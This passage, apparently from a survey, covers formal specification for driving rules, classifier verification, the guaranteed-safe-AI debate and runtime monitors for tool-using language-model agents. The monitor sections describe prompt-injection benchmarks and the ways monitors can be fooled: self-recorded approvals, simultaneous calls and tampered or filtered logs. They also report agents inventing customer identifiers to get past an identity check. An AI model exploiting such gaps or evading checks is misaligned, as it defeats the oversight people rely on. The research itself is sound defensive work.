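Courts have filled some of the gaps in the traffic code. The code does not define overtaking, which could mean changing lanes, passing and returning, or only passing. Esterle and colleagues follow a 1968 German ruling that passing is enough. The code also requires an overtaking vehicle to be "substantially" faster than the other vehicle. A court set the minimum speed difference for trucks at 10 km/h, and Esterle and colleagues applied it to cars because they found no other figure.

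Some terms have no ruling to follow. Drivers may pass on the right in dense traffic, but the law gives no number for "dense", so Esterle and colleagues chose eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. The ban on passing on the right also has exceptions for built-up areas and for exit, acceleration and deceleration lanes. Their legal analysis lists the exception for deceleration lanes, but their final formula omits it.

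Traffic rules sometimes conflict. Vehicles already on a motorway have the right of way over vehicles joining it. But where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let the others merge alternately. Esterle and colleagues consider these rules contradictory, because the traffic code does not make the second an exception to the first. A driver whose lane is ending may not force the merge, and after a collision courts often divide the blame. A court can do this after hearing what happened, but a controller needs a rule that settles beforehand who goes first.

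One solution is a rulebook, which ranks rules by importance. A car could then cross a solid line if that were the only way to avoid hitting a cyclist. The ranking becomes part of the specification, and someone has to justify it. Most people would rank the cyclist's safety above the rule against crossing the line, but they may disagree about how much risk to passengers is acceptable to protect someone outside the car.

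### Measuring drivers against the formulas

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, mostly from drone footage of German motorways. Of these, 62.92% kept the safe distance throughout, 77.92% kept to the speed limit, and 36.56% obeyed all the rules that the researchers evaluated together. Each recording lasts only several seconds, so presumably far fewer drivers obey every rule for a whole journey.

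Esterle and colleagues measured how much of the time drivers broke a rule, instead of counting the vehicles that broke it. Drivers were too close to the car ahead about 8% of the time at a German merging point and about 4% at a Chinese one. Roughly a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the car behind. The safe-distance rule has no exception for cutting in, so some of these violations probably came from drivers another car had just cut in front of. In the American recordings, drivers violated the three-second rule by about 10% on average.

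These violation rates depend on the formulas as well as the drivers. Esterle and colleagues used recorded traffic to find errors in their definitions, and they suggest that a violation rate near 100% would probably indicate a faulty rule. A rate of 37% is harder to interpret, because the drivers may be following too closely or the formula may demand more than the law does. Loosening the formula until most drivers satisfy it would make the specification permit their bad habits.

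Networks that learn from human driving can pick up human drivers' habits. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) tests whether a model trained on expert demonstrations, which did not always obey the rules themselves, follows the UK Highway Code. The model met a safe-speed rule in 98.4% of cases in poor visibility and in every case on wet roads, but in only 43.6% on ice. Further training guided by the formal rule raised compliance on ice to 100%, although compliance with another rule reached only about 86% to 90% with two of the training methods.

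A specification for an automated car must also allow for other road users breaking traffic rules. *SinD 2.0* (2026), which presents a dataset of drone recordings from several cities, shows that violation rates vary strongly between intersections and warns against assuming that others follow the rules. A proof that assumes everyone stops at red lights may therefore hold at one intersection but be nearly worthless at another.

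Formal traffic rules are already useful for monitoring. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that checked 20 automated driving systems at a Chinese competition. The cars drove on real roads among simulated vehicles, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. The results suggest that many systems treat other road users as physical obstacles and don't represent who has legal priority. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the German safe-distance rule to check driving decisions proposed by a language model. But writing the rules is still slow. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) reports that no fully automated process yet turns the text of a traffic law into logic ready for deployment.

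### Sentences as boxes of numbers

A sentence changes by whole letters or words, not gradually like the brightness of an image, and adding "not" can reverse its meaning. Verifiers therefore work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text.

The safeNLP benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues used in the 2025 competition, represents each sentence by an embedding of 30 numbers. Each property requires a classifier to give the same answer everywhere in a box drawn around the embeddings of paraphrases. The benchmark has 1,080 properties, and its classifiers have only 128 hidden units, a size that current verifiers handle easily.

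An invented example with two numbers per sentence shows what such a proof covers. Suppose a chatbot must recognise when a user asks whether it is a machine, and three ways of asking have these embeddings:

- "Are you a robot?": (0.2, 0.9)
- "Is this a bot?": (0.3, 0.6)
- "Am I talking to a machine?": (0.4, 0.5)

The smallest box around the paraphrases' embeddings runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first number and 0.5 to 0.9 in the second. It also contains the corner (0.4, 0.9), which may not correspond to any sentence. If it doesn't, and the classifier fails only there, the verifier reports a real violation of the property that no user could trigger. With 30 numbers per embedding, a box has about a billion corners, so a few dozen paraphrases leave almost all of it empty.

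The box may also contain unrelated sentences. If "Is this robot for sale?" has the embedding (0.35, 0.7), the property requires the classifier to treat it as a question about the chatbot, so a proof would guarantee that the classifier gets it wrong. The proof may also miss relevant sentences. "Is there a human there?" is a question about the chatbot, but its embedding might be (0.5, 0.8), which is outside the box. Enlarging the box to include it would probably bring in more unrelated sentences too.

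The proof also doesn't cover the program that computes the embeddings, which is usually a far larger network than the classifier. If that program places two sentences with opposite meanings at nearly the same point, the classifier can't distinguish them, however robust it is.

The proof adds little for a sentence that someone has already typed, because running the classifier gives its answer directly. It is useful for sentences that nobody has tried, but only if someone can show that their embeddings fall inside the box. Developers can estimate how often they do by collecting new paraphrases and counting how many land in the box. If 90 out of 100 do, that gives a statistical estimate for similar paraphrases, but it doesn't prove that everything a user could ask will land there.

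A specification can use a box in embedding space to represent sentences similar to a given one. Even if the box contained exactly the right sentences, the specification would require only that they all get the same answer. People usually want more from a chatbot, for example that it never gives harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so a specification that ruled out harmful advice would need to include a model of much of the world.

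### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed building AI systems around such a model. They ask for three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

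The first two correspond to Seshia and colleagues' E and Φ, which the proposal extends from cars and aircraft to AI systems in general, including ones more capable than humans. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is too weak for such systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues want a change like the one in bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

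Specifications become harder to write as tasks become more open-ended. For example, it is hard to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because people disagree about borderline cases of harm. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until the system starts optimising for it, when it might learn to discourage complaints.

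Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to specification from level 0, with no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. At level 3, people write formal rules for limited properties. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula that uses neural networks to recognise concepts such as "pedestrian", with the drawbacks described in the previous section. Level 5 combines smaller specifications that AI writes and humans check.

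A verifier could check each proposed action before the system carries it out. The guarantee would then not have to cover the network's weights, and the system could remain a black box.

### Models, costs and missing specifications

Critics of the proposal focus on the gap between a model and the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers used a formal tool to show that its software was free of certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

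Dickson considers the more serious AI risks far harder to model than a landing. Predicting whether an unfamiliar virus harms people would require simulating a human body, which has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell. A program also can't classify a photograph as misinformation without knowing how people will use it, because even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context.

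Dickson also objects that checking a proof does not show that the real machine matches it. Suppose a DNA synthesis machine comes with a proof that it cannot make a dangerous pathogen. The buyer can check the proof on a computer, but also needs to know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, without a defect or a hidden change. A user of a chatbot on a remote server cannot inspect the machine it runs on at all.

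Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and that this effort might be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also considers networks with billions of weights intractable to verify, and says that proofs over real numbers are irrelevant to networks that use floating-point arithmetic. The intractability claim agrees with the results in the third section, but the floating-point claim is too strong, since a proof does carry over if its margin is larger than the possible rounding error. Neither claim applies to a verifier that checks only a system's proposed actions.

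The company Galois sees the lack of a specification as a bigger obstacle to verifying most software than the proof. Its *Specifications Don't Exist* distinguishes difficult tasks from expensive ones. Verifying a widely used compiler would be enormously expensive, but researchers know how to do it because they have verified a compiler before. Nobody could start verifying a web browser, because nobody can say precisely what it should do.

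Galois spent several years trying to formalise the PDF format, which has an official standard and many implementations. Most files in a large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly broken. PDF readers try to open faulty files, since users blame the reader when a file won't open, and each reader repairs them a little differently. The resulting specification described neither what existing readers do nor what they should do. A chatbot has no official standard, so a specification for one is likely to be even harder to write.

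In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental as well as practical limits, partly because even simplified forms of checking a system's own meaning are NP-complete. As with ReLU networks, this result concerns the worst case and does not rule out a proof for a particular system.

### The proponents' replies

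Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that the model should include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a system that takes ten steps per second, an ε of one in a million guarantees a probability of at least 99.9% over 100 seconds but only about 42% over a day. The calculation requires a trustworthy value for ε, which is hard to obtain for rare events.

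One suggestion is to treat human behaviour as a set of possibilities and require the system to be safe for every one of them. As with the limit on a detector's error, the set can be too narrow to include what real drivers do, or so wide that no controller can meet the requirement.

Another, weak reply is that sufficiently accurate models must be possible because an AI system capable of threatening humanity would need accurate plans. A harmful plan has to predict only one course of events well enough to succeed, whereas a safety proof must cover every course of events that the system could set off. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. For example, an engineer can dispute the 10.5 metres per second squared in the safe-distance rule because it is written down.

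Supporters also say that critics attack a broader claim than the one supporters make. A reader of Dickson's essay objected that the proposal includes synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and that checking DNA for this doesn't require simulating a human body. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, a program can compare each order with the list. It is realistic to prove that the synthesiser rejects every sequence on the list, but a new pathogen not on the list would pass.

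Proponents also argue that engineers can design a system so that a proof is possible, rather than verify whatever system they already have. For example, they can replace a network with ordinary code, or require an untrusted AI to supply a proof with every design it proposes. A small trusted program then checks the proof and rejects the design if the proof fails. Hatfield-Dodds supports using verified software where it works, but expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks. Recognising pedestrians is probably one of them.

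The effort required to produce proofs has become a weaker objection. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to automate much of the expert work, and by late 2026 AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of major theorems. Galois predicts that if proofs became easy to produce, verified compilers and operating-system kernels would soon follow, but progress would then stall for lack of specifications.

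Dalrymple and colleagues think AI can also help write specifications, by proposing them, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates conflict. For the safe-distance rule, it might raise the case of a car that weaves along the lane marking, but someone would still have to decide whether the driver behind that car is breaking the rule.

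## Temporal rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as programs that search a database, send email or transfer money. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call containing the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next message or call. The trace of a run consists of its messages, calls and results.

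### Why monitors check tool calls

As the third section showed, verifiers can prove very little about networks as large as the models behind these agents. Tool calls are much easier to check because they have a fixed format. For a call such as "delete file A", a program can read the tool's name and arguments without interpreting free text.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) points out that an agent's reasoning affects outside systems only through its tool calls. A monitor placed between the model and its tools can therefore check each call against the rules before it runs. The rules don't refer to the model's weights, so a developer can switch models and keep the rules as long as the tools stay the same.

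This approach misses harm that needs no tool, such as bad advice in a reply. Some tools are also hard to monitor. If a tool can run any script, its name reveals little about what a particular script will do.

Rules for agents need to refer to earlier events, because checking each tool call in isolation would miss many problems. For example, a deletion may be wrong because nobody approved it, and a payment may be wrong because the account number came from a stranger's email.

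### From a sentence to a verdict

Consider the rule "a deletion needs an earlier approval of that object". A first attempt in linear temporal logic is

G(delete → O approved),

where O is the "once" operator from the traffic rules, here without a time limit. This formula lets an agent get approval to delete file A and then delete file B. The rule needs a variable for the object:

G ∀o (delete(o) → O approved(o)).

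In words, whenever the agent deletes an object o, someone has approved deleting it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses rules of this form, written in metric first-order temporal logic. The logic is first-order because its formulas can have variables for things such as files or accounts. Its operators can also have time limits, as in metric temporal logic, so O[0,24] approved(o) requires an approval within the last 24 hours.

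Before a monitor can check the formula, software has to turn the log into events. In an invented run, this could look as follows:

| Step | What happens | Event | Approved so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent searches for old files | none | none | no violation |
| 2 | The user approves deleting file A | approved(A) | A | no violation |
| 3 | The agent deletes file A | delete(A) | A | no violation |
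| 4 | The agent deletes file B | delete(B) | A | violation |

At each step, the monitor reports every object o that satisfies the violation formula delete(o) ∧ ¬O approved(o). At step 4, the only such object is file B.

The rule may still be weaker than its author intended. If the agent later creates a new file A and deletes it, the old approval still counts. A stricter version requires a new approval for each deletion:

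G ∀o (delete(o) → P(¬delete(o) S approved(o))).

P ("previously") also comes from the traffic rules. p S q ("since") means that q held at some point and p has held at every step after it. The formula therefore requires that o was approved and was not deleted between that approval and the current deletion.

### Five rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested five rules on recorded runs, without running any agent. Each rule requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action:

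- deleting or cancelling something
- disabling a protection
- moving money
- sending data to others
- changing settings or operating a device

A program classified the calls by keywords in the tools' names, such as "delete" or "transfer". Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other material that the agent reads. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a chain of calls that look harmless one by one. R-Judge contains 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The table shows how often at least one rule fired:

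| Recorded runs | Successful attacks or unsafe records | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| AgentDojo, Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| AgentDojo, travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| STAC | 71.8% | none in the collection |
| R-Judge | 23.6% | 16.3% |

The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o. Across 22 models, the rules fired on 48% to 92% of successful attacks and 17% to 35% of harmless runs. For GPT-4o, a rule fired before the final harmful call in about half of the successful attacks, so a monitor running alongside the agent could have raised an alarm in time. Because of the false alarms, Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the rules to choose runs for human review, not to block calls automatically.

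They attribute the poor precision to the logs. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs for GPT-4o contains an approval event, because the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone. The condition "unless someone approved it" therefore never applies, and the rules flag every risky action. A list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts. Many legitimate banking tasks triggered a rule because such tasks often involve payments.

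Apart from the problems with the logs, the rule can be stricter than the user wanted. If a user writes "pay this bill", most people would count that as approval of the payment, but the rule requires a separate approval event.

STAC has a similar gap, since only 3 of its 483 chains contain a user's approval before the harmful step. By contrast, in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the user gives permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. Logs can therefore contain approvals if the agent has to ask for them. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

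Simplifying the log can also hide attacks. Chain 395 in STAC consists of four calls: search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. The program ignores the first two and records

approval(395), then destructive(395).

The number identifies only the chain, so the monitor cannot check whether the approval and the deletion concern the same object. The rule reports no violation, although every chain in STAC is an attack. The word "confirm" in a tool's name also doesn't prove that a person confirmed anything.

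Keywords caused another error. An early version of the program treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. "Slack" contains the same letters, so inviting a user to Slack counted as approval for everything that followed. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

### Adding identities and times

Rules work better when the log identifies the people and objects involved. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the approval rule for payments with one that fires only if the recipient never appeared in earlier account data:

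G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p)).

On GPT-4o's banking runs, the new rule cut false alarms from 11 to 6 of the 25 harmless runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. With so few harmless runs, the drop in false alarms could be chance, but in 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

Temporal rules for agents depend on a trustworthy log. Part of an agent's log comes from outside sources, so attackers may be able to tamper with that part and change the monitor's verdict. A rule should specify which entries the monitor may trust.

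The three collections record the order of events but not their times, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test time limits. One rule allows an agent to export data only if the user consented within the last 24 hours. The monitor accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected the same export after 48 hours. The test shows that the logic can express the rule, but it doesn't measure how often real agents break it.

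Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event:

- the time, the session and who acted
- the tool, the action, the object and the recipient
- the source of the data and how far to trust it
- an identifier for any approval
- the system's state before and after

Most of this information is available when the agent makes the call, but an approval field stays empty if the user never has a chance to approve.

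### When a monitor sees enough

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives an exact condition for whether a monitor's view of a run is enough to answer a question. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor sees of a trace τ, and let b(τ) be the correct answer for that trace. The view is sufficient if, for all possible traces τ and τ′,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

A monitor can judge every run correctly only if runs with identical logs have the same correct answer. Suppose one agent gets approval to delete file A and deletes A, while another gets the same approval but deletes file B. If the log omits file names, both runs are recorded as "approval, deletion". The first deletion is legitimate and the second is not, so no monitor that relies on this log can judge both correctly. Blocking both would prevent the unapproved deletion but also stop the legitimate one.

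Ferrando notes that a monitor can receive a yes or no about approval instead of the password used to give it, provided that a trusted program supplies the answer and links it to the right task. The model's own statement that someone approved an action is not evidence of approval.

Filtering can also distort time limits that are measured in events. Suppose a rule requires approval within the last six events, and the approval is eight events old. If a filter removes three routine events that came after the approval, it appears to be only five events old and to satisfy the rule.

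Even a correct verdict prevents harm only if the monitor can stop the call. Ferrando proves that blocking keeps the completed actions safe under four assumptions:

- Every action passes through a point where the monitor can stop it.
- The system checks and carries out actions one at a time, so the monitor knows what has already happened.
- The monitor rejects every action that would break the rule, and the system waits for its verdict.
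- A rejection or a failure of the monitor really does stop the action.

An agent that can reach a tool by another route breaks the first assumption. Simultaneous calls can break the second. If an agent may spend up to 100 dollars in total, two simultaneous payments of 60 dollars could both pass because the monitor checks each before the other has happened. Some systems let a call through when the monitor takes too long, which breaks the last assumption.

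Attempts and completed actions need separate rules. If the rule is "the agent never requests an unapproved deletion", a blocked request still violates it. No later event can undo the violation, so a monitor that blocks whenever the rule is violated would block everything from then on. For the agent to continue after a blocked request, the rule must prohibit completing an unapproved deletion rather than requesting one.

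### Agent-C: making the next call obey the rules

Agent-C checks temporal rules as the model generates tool calls. Its rule language, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), includes terms such as "before", "after" and "for all". Under one rule for an online shop, the agent must successfully look up the customer by email before it reads the details of an order, and the order must belong to that customer.

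For each proposed call, Agent-C does the following:

1. It retrieves any facts the rules need, such as who owns the order.
2. It translates the rules, the trace so far and the proposed call into a first-order formula.
3. It uses the SMT solver Z3 to determine whether the run can still end in a way that satisfies the rules.
4. If so, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

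If the model's weights are available, Agent-C can go back to the start of the rejected call and continue from there. With models available only through a company's server, it has to send the whole prompt again. After too many failed attempts, it records an error instead of making the call.

The solver looks for one acceptable ending because requiring every ending to be acceptable would be too strict. For example, a rule may require the agent to close every file it opens. After the agent opens a file, some endings break the rule, but the agent can still obey it by closing the file.

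Kamath and colleagues proved that if a trace satisfies the rules in this sense, it still does after any call that Agent-C allows. They tested the system on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks:

| Model and tasks | Runs that obeyed the rules, without → with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
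| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

For each setting, the Agent-C paper also includes 17 tasks in which the user tries to make the agent break the rules. On the retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request 29.4% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. With the open model Qwen3-32B, Agent-C raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

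The 100% compliance rate applies only to the rules that Kamath and colleagues wrote by hand from the shop's and airline's policies. It doesn't show that those rules state the policies correctly. It also doesn't show that the agent was useful, since an agent that makes no calls would obey any rule that only restricts calls. Each model completed fewer than half of the airline tasks without breaking the rules.

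The result also depends on how the system records approvals. Kamath and colleagues added a tool, action_confirmed, that records that the user agreed. The model apparently calls this tool itself, so it could record an approval that the user never gave, and the solver would accept it. The guarantee also assumes that no other program changes the shop's data during the check. Agent-C marks runs that end with a required action missing as errors, and the guarantee does not cover them.

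### ProbGuard: estimating the risk ahead

Agent-C allows a call as long as the agent can still obey the rules, even if it will probably break them. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) instead estimates how likely a future violation is. The paper gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

An expert chooses yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each possible combination of these facts is a state. ProbGuard counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another and turns the counts into probabilities. It adds one to the count of every possible move so that moves missing from the recordings don't get a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

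Suppose the stove is on. From the kitchen, the robot finishes and turns the stove off with probability 0.7, and leaves the room with probability 0.3. Once away, it returns in time with probability 0.6 and stays away too long with probability 0.4. Let k and a be the probabilities of remaining safe from the kitchen and from elsewhere:

k = 0.7 + 0.3a

a = 0.6k

Solving these gives k ≈ 0.85 and a ≈ 0.51. ProbGuard intervenes when the robot leaves the kitchen if the threshold is 0.7, and while the robot is still in the kitchen if the threshold is 0.9.

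Wang and Wei tested two ways for ProbGuard to intervene in simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini. It either stops the agent or adds a warning to the prompt and lets the agent choose again.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning, threshold 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop, threshold 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop, threshold 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |

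At the same threshold, stopping the agent prevented more unsafe runs than warning it, but left most tasks unfinished.

ProbGuard works without information about how an agent chooses its actions, so Wang and Wei also tested it on a simulated self-driving car that doesn't use a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, though in one of the seven scenarios the warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead. Higher thresholds gave earlier warnings in some scenarios, but the false-alarm rate on safe runs rose to 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

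These estimates lack the statistical guarantee that the method can provide in principle. Wang and Wei used 30 recorded runs per scenario, but the guarantee would need at least 185 for the car and 530 for the household tasks. The Markov chain also doesn't account for how the agent reached its current state. For example, if a robot that has already left the kitchen twice is more likely to leave again, the chain doesn't reflect this unless one of the chosen facts records the earlier exits.

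### Blocking unsafe actions and finishing tasks

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) systematically reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for agents. It gives seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, "very low", meaning further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. The seven include the claims about Agent-C's 100% result and ProbGuard's early warnings. Most of the claims rest on one or two studies of narrow tasks.

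In a single study on τ-bench with the open models GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this gap the "verifier tax". After a blocked call, the agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check, then got stuck when the monitor blocked those attempts too.

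Dantas and colleagues think this refutes the assumption that blocking unsafe actions is enough for safe task completion. Their study shows that the assumption can fail, but other results suggest that the effect of blocking on task completion depends heavily on the system. With Agent-C and its rules, the small model Qwen3-8B completed 42% of retail tasks and 39% of airline tasks on the same benchmark without breaking those rules, compared with 11% and 12% without Agent-C. Agent-C has the model generate another call after a rejection, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies, although they also used different models and rules.

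Xiao and colleagues also found that their monitor barely reduced success on permitted requests in SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures. Success fell from 91% to 90%, while the share of forbidden requests that the agent correctly refused rose from 32% to 98%. When the monitor blocks a call, it returns the reason and, where possible, what the agent must do first. These figures are not directly comparable with the 5% because they measure safety and success on separate tasks.

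Only one person did the review's original screening. When three of the authors later repeated the search, they found ten earlier papers that they agreed it should have included. The review also gives task completion with ProbGuard as 80.4%, but that figure is a share of the completion rate without ProbGuard. With ProbGuard, the agent completed 47.74% of tasks.

### Harms that fixed rules can express

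Kekatos and colleagues divide rules for agents into four kinds, according to what a monitor needs to know:

| The rule depends on | Example | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The current call | No payment above 100 dollars | The tool's name and arguments |
| Earlier events | Delete only objects that someone approved | Approvals and the identity of each object |
| Elapsed time | Export data only within 24 hours of consent | Reliable timestamps |
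| The meaning of text | Never send misleading medical advice | A judgement about what the text means |

Fixed rules suit the first three kinds. They can also find violations that a check of the final result would miss. Xiao and colleagues examined runs of Claude 3.7 that had passed τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. In 97% to 99% of those runs, the agent broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. That rule is easy to check, but breaking it probably harms nobody, so the number of violations is a poor measure of harm.

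Rules about tool calls cannot detect an attack that changes only what the agent writes. On the AgentDojo benchmark, Xiao and colleagues used rules that block certain actions when their target comes from untrusted text. The rules cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, although they relied on lists of legitimate targets taken partly from the benchmark's solutions. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call. In the other 18%, the harmful calls contained only legitimate values, such as a real colleague's address.

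Researchers disagree about how much harm falls outside fixed rules. Kekatos and colleagues detected 23.6% of the unsafe records in R-Judge and argue that this marks a limit for rules about the structure of a run, because most of the benchmark's unsafe records involve harms such as misinformation or bad advice. But Xiao and colleagues detected 87.0% of the unsafe records on the same benchmark, and 97.0% of their alarms were correct, so 23.6% is not a limit for fixed rules in general. Their rules came from R-Judge's own list of risks and could also search messages for patterns of words, so they may work less well elsewhere.

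A monitor cannot determine what a message means by searching it for words. If a rule requires that an email about a patient go only to the patient's doctor, the monitor can check the address, but that check won't detect a wrong dose in the email. A developer could use a classifier to flag misleading advice, but the monitor's verdict would then depend on the classifier's accuracy, as with the pedestrian detector in an earlier section.

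## Deriving specifications from data or from plain language

Researchers wrote the agent rules in the previous section by hand. Two methods avoid the need to write a specification in logic. Specification mining searches for a formula that fits recorded behaviour. Translation uses a language model to turn a plain-language request into a formula.

### Learning a formula from recorded runs

Specification mining usually starts with traces that someone has labelled as good or bad. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) defines the problem as finding a formula φ that every good trace satisfies and every bad trace violates. Its algorithm, GR1MINE, looks for formulas in a part of linear temporal logic called GR(1), where certain assumptions about the surroundings imply certain guarantees from the system. Each trace has a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever. The search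 works as follows:

1. Limit each condition in the formula to one atomic proposition or its negation.
2. Take the smallest template, which has one assumption and one guarantee.
3. Encode the question "can any choice of conditions separate the good traces from the bad ones?" as a problem for a SAT solver.
4. If the solver finds a solution, read the formula from it and stop.
5. Otherwise, try the next larger template. When the templates run out, allow one more proposition per condition and return to step 2.

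Suppose the propositions are "warning" and "braking", and there are three traces. In one good trace, warnings and braking alternate forever. In the other, neither ever happens. In the bad trace, the warning goes on and off forever and the car never brakes. The smallest template is

G F a → G F b,

which means that if a keeps happening, b keeps happening. The bad trace must violate the formula, so b has to be "braking", the only condition that doesn't keep occurring there. The car never brakes in the second good trace either, so a must be absent from that trace but keep occurring in the bad one. Only "warning" fits, and the algorithm returns G F warning → G F braking.

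This formula is probably weaker than the engineer wanted, because a car that brakes after every hundredth warning satisfies it. A bad trace of such a car would rule the formula out, but someone has to think of adding that trace.

Specifications are harder to mine from traces when timing matters. If a car brakes one second after a warning in a good trace and eight seconds after it in a bad one, a formula about order alone cannot separate the traces, because the events come in the same order. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) notes that tools for untimed logic handle thousands of traces, and converts the timed problem into an untimed one.

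For real-valued signals, most methods first find the structure of an STL formula and then fit its numbers, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data* (2024). An earlier section used the structure "whenever the gap is below c, it is at least c again within d seconds". Raising c only makes this rule stricter, so binary search can find the highest c that fits the data. With gaps of 9, 6, 4, 3, 6 and 8 metres and d fixed at 2 seconds, the search tries c = 5, which fits, then 7.5 and 6.25, which do not, then 5.625, which does, and it gradually approaches 6.

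*Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) points out that fitting parameters one at a time gives some of them priority. For the template "the gap returns to at least c metres within d seconds", the fitting order can produce two different rules that both fit the same six readings. If the miner starts with d at 4 and fits c first, it gets c = 8, so the rule becomes "the gap returns to at least 8 metres within 4 seconds". If it starts with c at 0 and fits d first, it gets d = 0 and then c = 3, so the rule becomes "the gap is never below 3 metres".

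Templates require someone who knows what to look for, but without them there are soon too many formulas to search. *Learning to Estimate System Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) tries to avoid both problems by training neural networks to generate a formula directly from a trace.

### Why mined formulas include faults

A specification miner has no information about what the system should have done. If it looked for the largest following distance that every driver in the German motorway recordings kept, it would return the distance kept by the driver who followed most closely. It would also pick up coincidences, such as "the wipers are always off" if all the recordings came from sunny days.

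Some specification miners return rules that don't always hold in the data. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) describes Texada, which takes a template from the user and returns every matching formula that meets chosen thresholds for support and confidence. Roughly, support is the number of times a rule applied, and confidence is the share of those cases in which it held. A confidence threshold of 90% allows a rule that drivers break 5% of the time, but it also allows a bad habit that 95% of drivers share.

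Labelling the traces helps, but whoever labels them must judge which behaviour is acceptable. Without labels, someone responsible for the system must judge whether the mined formula describes acceptable behaviour. Even an unapproved formula can reveal changes in behaviour. If a new version of a controller violates a formula that the old version always satisfied, an engineer can check whether the new behaviour is better or worse.

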